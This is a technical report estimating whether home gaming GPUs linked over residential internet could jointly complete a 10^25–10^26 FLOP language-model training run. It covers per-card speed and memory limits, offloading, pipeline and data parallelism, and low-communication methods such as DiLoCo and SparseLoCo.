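# Could pooled gaming GPUs complete a frontier-scale AI training run?

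## The question and the quantities it turns on

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on computers in many places that exchange results over the internet instead of a data center's private network. Several small companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have trained language models with billions of parameters this way. The largest models are still trained in data centers full of specialized chips. But gaming graphics cards (GPUs, or graphics processing units) do the same kind of arithmetic, and people have millions of them at home. The question is whether enough of these cards, joined over home internet connections, could complete a training run as large as those of the leading AI companies.

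The size of a training run here means the total amount of arithmetic it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two reference sizes for this question are 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times as many.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, has studied the broader question of decentralized training on any kind of hardware. Its paper *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. Training on gaming GPUs is harder than the general case, mainly because they have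 little memory.

### How training uses arithmetic

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in large tables (matrices) that are stacked in layers. Training is the search for good parameter values.

The search goes in steps, each on a fresh batch of text. In the forward pass, the batch's tokens go through the layers from first to last, and the software measures how far the model's predictions were from the tokens that followed. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower that error. A program called the optimizer then updates the parameters, shifting each one slightly in the direction that reduces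 the error. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, two older language models, trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

The cost of all this follows a simple rule. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, so every token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs twice as much, because at each layer it has two things to compute: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs in order to continue. That makes 4 FLOP more, and 6 altogether:

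training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out the update, which takes a few operations per parameter but happens only once per batch. It also leaves out part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is minor unless the text sequences are very long. Epoch AI applies the rule to INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, and gets 6 × 10^22 FLOP from 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 170 times larger (our calculation).

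The rule applies directly to dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through a small part of the network, so only the parameters each token uses count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A dense model of that size would need 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that each token used only about 38 billion parameters (our calculation).

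A developer can use 10^25 FLOP to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The usual guide is the Chinchilla scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained many models at DeepMind to find the balance of model size and text that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI summarizes it as 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and 20N tokens, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting that equal to 10^25 gives N ≈ 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens (our calculation). The rest of this report uses this dense 290-billion-parameter model as its example. For 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or about three times as many of each for ten times the compute.

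Developers often depart from the ratio. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the rule implies 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter (our calculation). Smaller models trained on more text take less compute to run after training. They also need less memory, which helps on home computers. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens would use the same 10^25 FLOP (our calculation) but take up roughly a third of the memory of a model that followed the ratio. By the Chinchilla law, it would also be somewhat worse than that model.

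### What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have bought

Most companies no longer publish their training compute, so the figures for well-known models are largely estimates. These come from Epoch AI, whose table ends in September 2025.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
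| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about half the compute that went into GPT-4, the best public model of early 2023. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk.

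The figures are accurate to little better than an order of magnitude. Inflection AI announced its own number, and the compute for Llama 3.1 and Pangu Ultra can be calculated with the rule above from their public parameter and token counts. For several closed models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute is public. Its separate list of models above 10^25 puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is less than a third of the figure in the table and below the 10^26 mark. Epoch AI describes even its "confident" records as accurate only to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty.

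Frontier training runs now far exceed both marks. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 50 times the lower mark and 5 times the higher one, and estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. There is probably a larger run by now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures from October 2026 that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 calculations, about twice Grok 4 and 100 times the lower mark.

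A coalition of gamers that completed a 10^25 FLOP training run would be repeating something a leading company could now do overnight. Epoch AI estimates that a site such as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could deliver about 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s for training. At that rate, if the whole site worked on one run, 10^25 FLOP would take a little over nine hours and 10^26 just under four days (our calculation).

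The higher mark still reflects current technology. In late 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The figure includes the further training that follows the main run. A commenter there noted that the company's biggest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" models. Even so, 10^26 FLOP evidently produces a far better model in 2026 than it did in early 2025, because training methods and data have improved. It is unclear how much a volunteer project would benefit from these improvements, since companies keep many of their methods secret.

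### A data center and a set of homes

Llama 3.1 405B trained on around 16,000 GPUs for around two months, according to Epoch AI. If gaming cards in 16,000 homes replaced those chips, the project would have problems with memory, network links and uptime, even leaving aside the speed of each card.

A chip can only compute with numbers that are in its memory or reach it quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the 290-billion-parameter example takes up 580 gigabytes before training adds anything else (our calculation), while a top gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Data-center GPUs have more, such as 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's widely used H100, but one alone still can't hold the model. Inside a server, links such as Nvidia's NVLink carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, so eight or more chips can work almost as if they were one. According to Epoch AI, home users typically upload at around 60 megabits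 (7.5 megabytes) a second. That is tens of thousands of times slower than the links inside a server, and sending the example's parameters once at that speed would take more than 21 hours (our calculation).

Gaming cards and data center chips differ in uptime by degree. Many data center chips also fail during a long run, but technicians on site can replace them, and one operator controls them all. A gaming card becomes unavailable whenever its owner wants to play or turns off the computer, and the owners of 16,000 cards have no reason to coordinate. The owners also have different cards, and not all of them can be trusted. Epoch AI considers these problems solvable with enough engineering and sees the slow connections as the more serious obstacle.

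Any large training run has to divide the work among machines, and there are two main ways to do that with home computers.

In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model (replicas) train at the same time on different text. Each replica does its own forward and backward passes, and then all of them pool their gradients so that every replica makes the same update. In a data center, this happens at every step. With 4 million tokens to a batch, the running example would need about 1.45 million such exchanges (our calculation), each involving a number for each of the 290 billion parameters. Over the internet, the practical remedy is to exchange less often, with each replica taking many steps alone before they all combine their changes to the model. This greatly reduces traffic, but it alters the training procedure somewhat and can make the resulting model worse.

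Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself. The machines form a chain of stages, with the first holding the first few layers, the second holding the next few, and so on. Each stage computes its layers and sends the results to the next, and in the backward pass gradients return the other way. No machine has to hold the whole model, which matters a great deal for cards with little memory. If the whole batch goes through at once, only one stage works at a time and most of the hardware sits idle, a problem engineers call a pipeline bubble. To reduce the idle time, they cut the batch into small portions and feed them in one after another, so that the stages work on different portions at once. However, the machines have to communicate constantly, and if one drops out, the chain is broken until another takes its place.

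Data and pipeline parallelism can be combined by spreading each replica over a chain of machines. According to Epoch AI, Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 GPUs arranged as 64 replicas of 8 pipeline stages, with 8 GPUs in each stage. The GPUs within a stage used tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications across chips and requires them to exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Developers do this only over fast links like NVLink. It isn't feasible between homes, so each stage of a home-based run has to fit on the hardware one household owns.

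### The card count

With these pieces the number of cards comes from one division:

cards = training compute ÷ (duration × peak FLOP/s × MFU × availability)

Duration is the length of the run in seconds, and peak FLOP/s is the speed on the card's specification sheet. No card sustains that speed in training. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the fraction of peak FLOP/s that ends up as useful training arithmetic. Availability is the fraction of the run that a given card spends online and working.

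An H100 is rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 60 days, MFU times availability was about 0.46, and if it took 75 days, about 0.37 (our calculation). So a well-run data center gets somewhat less than half of its chips' rated peak. Epoch AI assumes an MFU of 30% for Fairwater Atlanta, where the arithmetic is 8-bit and the rated peak is correspondingly higher.

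Halving any term in the denominator doubles the number of cards the project needs. Duration is the one term that organizers can choose, and a longer run needs fewer cards. Epoch AI notes, however, that training runs rarely last more than six months, because hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime and nobody wants to release a model that is already obsolete. Volunteers might be more patient than a company, but they would still be finishing a model designed a year or two earlier.

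Teams that train over the internet often report compute utilization, the share of time their machines spend computing rather than waiting for the network. This is always higher than MFU. A card that computes 80% of the time, and reaches 40% of its peak while computing, has a compute utilization of 80% and an MFU of 32%. The formula uses MFU, which already accounts for the waiting, so subtracting the waiting again would count it twice.

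The division so far gives the number of cards that would perform 10^25 operations. The resulting model may be worse than one that a data center trained with 10^25 operations, because replicas that train separately for long stretches improve less per operation. Statistical efficiency is the fraction of the compute spent that a single well-connected cluster would need to reach the same quality. Matching the data center's model, and not only its operation count, requires dividing by statistical efficiency as well. At a statistical efficiency of one half, the project needs twice the cards or twice the time.

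## What one gaming card can compute and hold

The number of gaming cards needed depends on how fast each one trains, and NVIDIA publishes several speeds for the same card. Memory matters just as much because it determines how many cards are needed to hold one copy of the model.

### Rated speed

Graphics cards do most of their training arithmetic in tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices. These cores run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Multiplying matrices also requires adding up long series of products, and a card can keep the running sum in either 16 or 32 bits. Training software normally uses 32 because a 16-bit sum accumulates rounding errors as it grows. Using a 32-bit sum halves the speed of the tensor cores on gaming cards but doesn't slow the H100.

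The table lists speeds in trillions of FLOP/s when sums are kept in 32-bit precision. The gaming card figures come from NVIDIA's description of its Blackwell generation, and the H100 figures come from NVIDIA's H100 product page. The RTX 5070 and 5070 Ti represent mid-range cards.

| Card | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71.2 | none | 24 | 936 | 350 |
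| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 330.3 | 24 | 1,008 | 450 |
| RTX 5070 | 61.7 | 123.5 | 12 | 672 | 250 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 87.9 | 175.8 | 16 | 896 | 300 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 419 | 32 | 1,792 | 575 |
| H100 (SXM) | 989.5 | 1,979 | 80 | 3,350 | 700 |

On paper, six RTX 4090s or sixteen RTX 5070s match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 does almost four times as much arithmetic per watt as an RTX 4090 or 5090 (our calculation). The RTX 3090 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so owners of older cards would have to train in 16-bit.

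The H100 speeds in the table are half of those on NVIDIA's product page, which lists 1,979 and 3,958 trillion FLOP/s. The product page figures are for sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed when a matrix has zeros in a regular pattern. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which don't have that pattern. NVIDIA's technical description of the H100 lists both dense and sparse rates for 16-bit arithmetic, at a preliminary 1,000 and 2,000 trillion FLOP/s.

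Gaming cards leave more room for this kind of mistake. The RTX 5090's 16-bit speed is 209.5 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit sums, 419 with 16-bit sums, and 838 with 16-bit sums and sparsity. Its 8-bit speed with 16-bit sums and sparsity is 1,676. The headline figure on NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, is 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations a second), which applies to 4-bit numbers with sparsity. That is 16 times the 209.5 in the table, so using it in the card-count formula would give a sixteenth of the cards the project needs.

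NVIDIA's technical tables give two conflicting figures for the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed with 32-bit sums. Its 2022 description of the card lists 660.6 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 330.3 trillion in the later document. Measurements of real training fit only the lower figure.

### Speed in real training

In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) described training software they wrote for gaming cards in a single computer. It does the main matrix multiplications in 8-bit and the steps that need more precision in 16-bit. They measured its speed on models of several sizes, using batches of 500,000 tokens and the fastest settings they found for each size. We calculated the last column using 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

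| Model size | Hardware | Tokens per second | MFU | Useful FLOP/s per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | One RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 1,400 | 70% | 0.6 × 10^14 |
| 7 billion | One RTX 4090 | 4,300 | 61% | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| 14 billion | One RTX 4090 | 2,000 | 55% | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 32 billion | Four RTX 4090s | 3,400 | 51% | 1.6 × 10^14 |

The largest model trained on a single RTX 4090 had 14 billion parameters. The card delivers about 1.8 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s on a 7-billion-parameter model, and only slightly less on larger models. At that speed, one card would need about 1,760 years to do 10^25 FLOP (our calculation).

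The software mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which run at different peak speeds, so the MFU column depends on the peak assumed for each. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Schultheis and Alistarh count 39.2 billion 8-bit operations and 3.9 billion 16-bit operations, which we take to be per token. At peaks of 330.3 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit and 165.2 trillion for 16-bit, an RTX 4090 running at full rated speed would process about 7,000 tokens a second. The measured 4,300 is 61% of that, which matches the reported MFU. If the card's 8-bit peak were 660.6 trillion, the same measurement would give an MFU of 36% (our calculation).

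So the 61% is a share of a blended peak of about 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Multiplying 61% by the card's 16-bit peak instead would give 1.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s, little more than half of what the card achieved. The same card, using 16-bit arithmetic throughout, trained the same model at 2,700 tokens a second, or about 1.1 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s (our calculation).

These utilization figures are higher than the 37% to 46% implied for Llama 3.1 405B, but that run required coordinating 16,000 chips, while the gaming cards ran inside one computer. Utilization is lower when cards have to wait for data sent over the internet.

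Most of the results are also short speed tests. The only model Schultheis and Alistarh trained from scratch had 1.5 billion parameters, and they used at most 30 billion tokens to train it. With the better of the two 8-bit formats they tried, its error stayed close to that of a 16-bit run. They only fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, meaning they gave existing models a little more training on a narrow task. They acknowledge that low-precision training often works in short runs but fails in longer ones.

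Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a longer run on gaming cards in *Puro-2B*. They trained a dense model of about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090s, with 8-bit arithmetic for the main multiplications throughout. Its benchmark results came close to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The run took 17.6 days, first on 24 cards and then on 96. By the 6-FLOP rule, it used about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and 10^25 FLOP is around 600 times as much (our calculation).

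Their cards sustained a median of 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the first phase and 1.9 × 10^14 in the second, or about 73% and 59% of the blended peak (the second percentage is our calculation). In Luo and colleagues' matched tests on five model sizes, 8-bit arithmetic raised the error slightly, which was equivalent to losing 2% of the compute. At 1.7 billion parameters, it made training 1.36 times as fast, for a net gain of 1.34 times. This is good evidence that 8-bit training on gaming cards works for trillion-token runs of small models, but weaker evidence that it would work for a model 145 times larger.

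Luo and colleagues put the cost of the run at under $6,900, based on 22,514 card-hours at about $0.31 each. They found no widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090, which they attribute to restrictions in NVIDIA's license, so they estimated the hourly rate by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. Some private providers confirmed similar prices. The total covers one repetition of the final run and excludes data preparation, preliminary experiments, failed runs, networking, storage and staff. The paper's title mentions $5,090 because a shorter version of the run, at about $4,400, was enough to beat the older Qwen2-1.5B.

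The hardware in this run was also very different from gaming PCs in separate homes. Each server held eight RTX 5090s, and the network between servers ran at 400 gigabits a second, more than 6,000 times the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The team modified NVIDIA's driver so that cards in the same server could exchange data directly, which NVIDIA disables on gaming cards. This raised the transfer speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes a second in each direction. Even so, the training speed of each card fell by about a fifth when the run grew from 24 to 96 cards, partly because exchanging gradients took up more of each step.

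### What fills the memory

During training, a card needs room for much more than the model's parameters. Most language models train with Adam or a close variant of it, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter according to the recent history of its gradients. With Adam and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter in 16-bit form, for the forward and backward passes | 2 |
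| Its gradient, in 16-bit form | 2 |
| A 32-bit master copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The master copy is there because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. If a parameter is 1 and the update is 0.0001, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits rounds the result back to 1. A 32-bit copy keeps the update, so many small updates can add up.

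At 16 bytes per parameter, a card with 24 GB of memory can hold the training state of 1.5 billion parameters. A 32 GB card can hold 2 billion, and an 80 GB H100 can hold 5 billion (our calculation). These are upper limits because the card must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Activations take up more memory when the card processes more text at once.

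Results from actual training runs agree with the arithmetic. Without Schultheis and Alistarh's memory-saving methods, a 16 GB card could train a 0.5-billion-parameter model but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. Luo and colleagues divided their 2-billion-parameter model into two pipeline stages on separate 32 GB cards, and later into four.

### Fitting a larger model on a card

A 7-billion-parameter model would need 112 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter (our calculation), but Schultheis and Alistarh trained one on a 16 GB card by combining several methods, each with its own drawback.

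One way to save memory is recomputation, in which the card discards most of the activations during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. At most, the card repeats the entire forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, or a third more arithmetic for the same training (our calculation). Discarding only the activations that take little computation to recalculate adds less time but saves less memory.

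Another way to save memory is to store Adam's two averages in 16 bits, which cuts them from 8 bytes per parameter to 4. Schultheis and Alistarh also keep the master copy in 16 bits. To avoid losing small updates, their software rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. An update one-hundredth the size of the smallest change the format can represent then changes the stored value about one time in a hundred. This adds some noise to training. Their pretraining results cover only a small model, so it is uncertain how well this would work for a 290-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens.

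Offloading saves the most memory on the card. It keeps data in the computer's main memory and copies it to the card when needed. The connection between the two is slow. Schultheis and Alistarh list 64 gigabytes a second for an RTX 4090, against about 1,000 for the card's own memory. But the card can compute one layer while it fetches the next. If it processes enough text at a time, the computing takes longer than the copying, and the transfers add almost no time. Recomputation helps by freeing the memory that processing more text at once requires.

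On the 16 GB card, they added these methods one after another:

- With recomputation and 16-bit averages, a model of 1.5 billion parameters fit, though the card could process only two text sequences at a time. Moving Adam's averages to main memory raised that to twelve.
- For 3 billion parameters, they also had to offload the master copy.
- For 7 billion, they offloaded the gradients as well. The card then held only about two layers at once, one that it was computing and one in transit.

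The 7-billion-parameter model took up 54 GB of main memory: about 42 GB for optimizer state, 7 GB for 8-bit parameters, and 5 GB for activations. According to Schultheis and Alistarh, that is about as much as even a high-end gaming computer has available. Storing data on a solid-state drive instead would make transfers about ten times slower, too slow to finish while the card computes.

Slower cards lose less of their speed to offloading. The RTX 5060 Ti has roughly a third of the RTX 4090's computing speed but the same connection to main memory, so each transfer has more time to finish while the card computes. It reached an MFU of 70% on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61% for the 4090. Mid-range gaming cards could therefore contribute computation close to in proportion to their speed, if their owners' computers had enough main memory.

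Several cards in one computer can also divide the training state among themselves, which is how four RTX 4090s trained a 32-billion-parameter model. These cards can't exchange data directly, so the data has to pass through main memory. Schultheis and Alistarh wrote their own copying routines for this, which raised the four cards' speed on a 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens a second. Few gamers own such a machine, so a coalition would have to plan for one card per home.

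### Cards per copy of the example model

At 16 bytes per parameter, the 290-billion-parameter example needs about 4.6 terabytes of memory. A single replica would fill about 190 cards with 24 GB each (our calculation).

Offloading reduces the number of cards needed. If only the 16-bit parameters and gradients stay on the cards, each parameter takes up 4 bytes there, and the replica needs about 1.2 terabytes, or about 50 cards. The remaining 12 bytes per parameter go to main memory and take up about 72 GB per computer. With 16-bit master copies and averages, this falls to 36 GB (our calculation). Keeping the optimizer's data in main memory adds little time because the optimizer runs only once per batch.

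Both card counts assume that the model can be cut anywhere and that activations take no space. A pipeline stage would normally consist of whole layers, since dividing the matrices within a layer requires fast links. If the example model had 100 layers, each would contain 2.9 billion parameters and, at 16 bytes per parameter, take up 46 GB, more than any gaming card can hold. Spreading the 190-card replica across a chain of homes therefore isn't practical, and a coalition would have to use offloading or numbers with fewer bits from the start.

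With 4 bytes per parameter on the card, one layer takes up 11.6 GB. Two layers would fill 23.2 GB of a 24 GB card and leave almost nothing for activations, so the card could realistically hold only one, and the replica would need 100 cards. A 32 GB card has room for two layers and their activations, which brings the count back to 50 (our calculation). Designers could also choose a model with more, smaller layers, which would be easier to distribute.

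More aggressive offloading might reduce the number of cards further. A single RTX 4090 can train a 14-billion-parameter model, and 21 cards each holding a share of that size would cover the whole example. But 7 billion parameters required 54 GB of main memory, so each computer would need about 108 GB if memory use grows in proportion (our calculation). The example's layers are also much larger than those of a 14-billion-parameter model, and holding two at once would fill most of the card's memory. Fifty cards is a more cautious planning figure.

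The model for 10^26 FLOP is harder still to fit in memory. With 910 billion parameters, each replica would need about 610 cards of 24 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 150 at 4 bytes. If the model had 130 layers, the parameters and gradients of a single layer would take up 28 GB, more than an RTX 4090 can hold (our calculation).

Fifty cards can hold the 10^25 model, but they would take 35 years to train it on 5.8 trillion tokens if each ran at 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s and never waited for the others (our calculation). A project would need many of these fifty-card replicas training in parallel.

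### Training a smaller model or a mixture of experts

A coalition could avoid dividing the model by choosing one that fits on a single card. Every RTX 4090 machine with enough main memory could hold a full copy of a 14-billion-parameter model, so homes would not have to pass activations to each other. In principle, training such a model for long enough could use 10^25 FLOP.

Training a 14-billion-parameter model with 10^25 operations would take about 120 trillion tokens of text (10^25 divided by 6 × 14 billion), roughly eight times what DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B trained on. That is about 8,500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla law (our calculation). The project would have to find far more good text than those models used, or repeat the same text many times with diminishing returns. Most of the compute would go into small improvements to a model that is too small,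 so the result would be less capable than larger models trained with the same compute.

Training small models well past the Chinchilla ratio can still be worthwhile. Puro-2B was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 14-billion-parameter model would train on 9.8 trillion tokens and use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a twelfth of the target (our calculation). That may well be a sensible project for gamers, but it would not be a frontier-scale run.

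The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would be a compromise, since its 17 trillion tokens are close to what large developers have used. Not counting activations, a replica would need about 67 cards of 24 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, or 17 if only parameters and gradients stayed on the cards (our calculation). Even 17 cards are far more than one home could supply.

Mixtures of experts make the memory problem worse, because the machines have to store every expert network, including those a given token doesn't use. Each expert also has its own gradients, master copy and Adam averages. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need 10.7 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 450 cards of 24 GB. A dense model that does the same arithmetic per token would have about 38 billion parameters and need only 25 cards. Per unit of total training compute, DeepSeek-V3 needs nearly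 seven times as much memory as the dense example (our calculation).

Offloading also works less well for such models. DeepSeek-V3 uses each parameter for only about one token in 18 on average, so a card does much less arithmetic for every byte it copies from main memory. By our calculation, the card would have to process about 18 times as many tokens at once to hide the transfers behind computation as well as it does with a dense model, and gaming cards don't have enough memory for those tokens' activations.

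## Sending training traffic over home internet connections

A fifty-card replica of the example model creates two kinds of internet traffic. The cards pass activations and gradients along the chain for every piece of text, and each card must also synchronize its parameters with the cards that hold the same layers in other replicas.

Epoch AI estimates that, without special methods, exchanging gradients between replicas would take about 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The estimate assumes plain data parallelism, with an exchange after every batch. With batches of 63 million tokens, the run needs about 235,000 updates. Each exchange sends one 32-bit number out and one back for each of the 671 billion parameters, which takes about 8 days at the typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. If exchanges had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have 600 million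 parameters.

Splitting the model across a chain of homes reduces how much data each card must exchange, because it shares gradients only for the parameters it holds. In a fifty-card replica, each card holds 5.8 billion parameters, and exchanging their gradients in 16 bits would take about 52 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. At 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s per card, the replica would process half a million tokens, a reasonable batch for one replica, in about 100 seconds. If it exchanged gradients after each batch, the cards would spend about 3% of their time computing (our calculation).

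### Fewer and smaller exchanges between replicas

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced the standard method for exchanging less often, DiLoCo, in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. All replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica r takes H inner steps on its own text with an ordinary optimizer, usually AdamW (a variant of Adam), and arrives at its own parameters, θ_r.
3. It calculates how far it has moved, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. This difference is called a pseudo-gradient because it takes the place of a gradient in the next update.
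4. The replicas send each other their pseudo-gradients and average them to get Δ.
5. Every replica makes the same outer step: m ← βm + Δ, then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

Here m is the outer momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients that keeps the model moving in directions the replicas' updates have repeatedly shared. The constant β sets how quickly old contributions fade, and α sets the size of the outer step. Only the fourth stage of the round uses the network, so traffic falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo used up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss of quality, though the loss grows with the number of replicas.

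The messages can also be smaller. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and Prime Intellect used 8 bits instead of 32 for INTELLECT-1. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, such as the k largest in each block of parameters (top-k sparsification). Each replica can also use error feedback, which means storing what it didn't send and adding it to its next message so that it isn't lost.

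Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all of these methods in an algorithm called SparseLoCo. The inner steps are the same as in DiLoCo. After them, each replica makes these updates, where e_r is its store of unsent changes:

e_r ← βe_r + Δ_r

s_r = Q(Top-k(e_r))

e_r ← e_r − s_r

θ ← θ − α × (average of s_r over all replicas)

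The first line shrinks the old contents of the store slightly (β is 0.95), then adds the new pseudo-gradient. The second picks the k largest entries in each block of 4,096 and quantizes them to 2 bits (Q). The replica sends the result, s_r, and subtracts it from its store. In the last line, every replica applies the same average.

SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo worked badly, possibly because the momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent. In SparseLoCo, the store of unsent changes seems to do the same job as momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues removed the outer momentum from DiLoCo, the loss (the model's average prediction error on text it hasn't trained on) rose from 2.76 to 2.87. It stayed at 2.76 when each replica kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every exchange, much as SparseLoCo does.

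They tested the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens:

| Method | Size of each message | Exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, exchanging gradients at every step | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 inner steps, 8 bits | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps, 3.12% of entries | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps, 0.78% of entries | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

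The version that sends 3.12% of entries cut total traffic by a factor of about 900 (our calculation) and almost matched ordinary training. Sending a random 3.12% instead raised the loss to 2.98. Quantizing to two bits worked as well as using 32, but using one bit raised the loss to 4.79. Longer gaps between exchanges also raised the loss, which was 2.78 at best with 50 inner steps. Covenant AI, where several of SparseLoCo's developers work, later used the method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

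At 3.12% density, a SparseLoCo message takes about 0.27 bits per parameter. A card holding 5.8 billion parameters would therefore send 1.6 Gbit, which takes 26 seconds to upload at 60 Mbit/s. The replica would take about 84 minutes to complete fifty inner steps of half a million tokens, so sending updates would take very little of the run (our calculation).

Receiving these messages could take much longer than sending them. Different replicas pick different entries, so combining their messages produces a larger one. If every card downloaded the messages of 99 other replicas, it would receive about 155 Gbit per round, which takes 43 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. A server could add the messages up first, but if the replicas chose their entries independently, the sum for 100 replicas would include about 96% of all parameters (our calculation). Home download speeds are usually higher than upload speeds,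 which helps, but a coalition with several hundred replicas would probably need relay servers and a compressed format for the combined update.

Even plain DiLoCo would be manageable here. By our calculation, a card using 8-bit numbers and 50 inner steps would spend about 26 minutes sending and receiving its share of the model, compared with 84 minutes computing. Gaming cards train a model of this size so slowly that they don't need to exchange updates very often.

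### Exchanging while the cards compute

In DiLoCo, the cards sit idle during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, divides the parameters into groups and synchronizes one group at a time while training continues. According to Epoch AI, combining this with 4-bit numbers reduced the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 compared with exchanging gradients at every step.

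SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging) instead averages the parameters themselves. In the version that *AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes, each replica makes its own update, and then all replicas replace the same small random set of parameters, such as 5%, with their average across replicas. Each replica keeps its own values for the other 95% until a later round selects them. Each round reduces the disagreement between replicas by about 5% on average, while their separate training increases it again.

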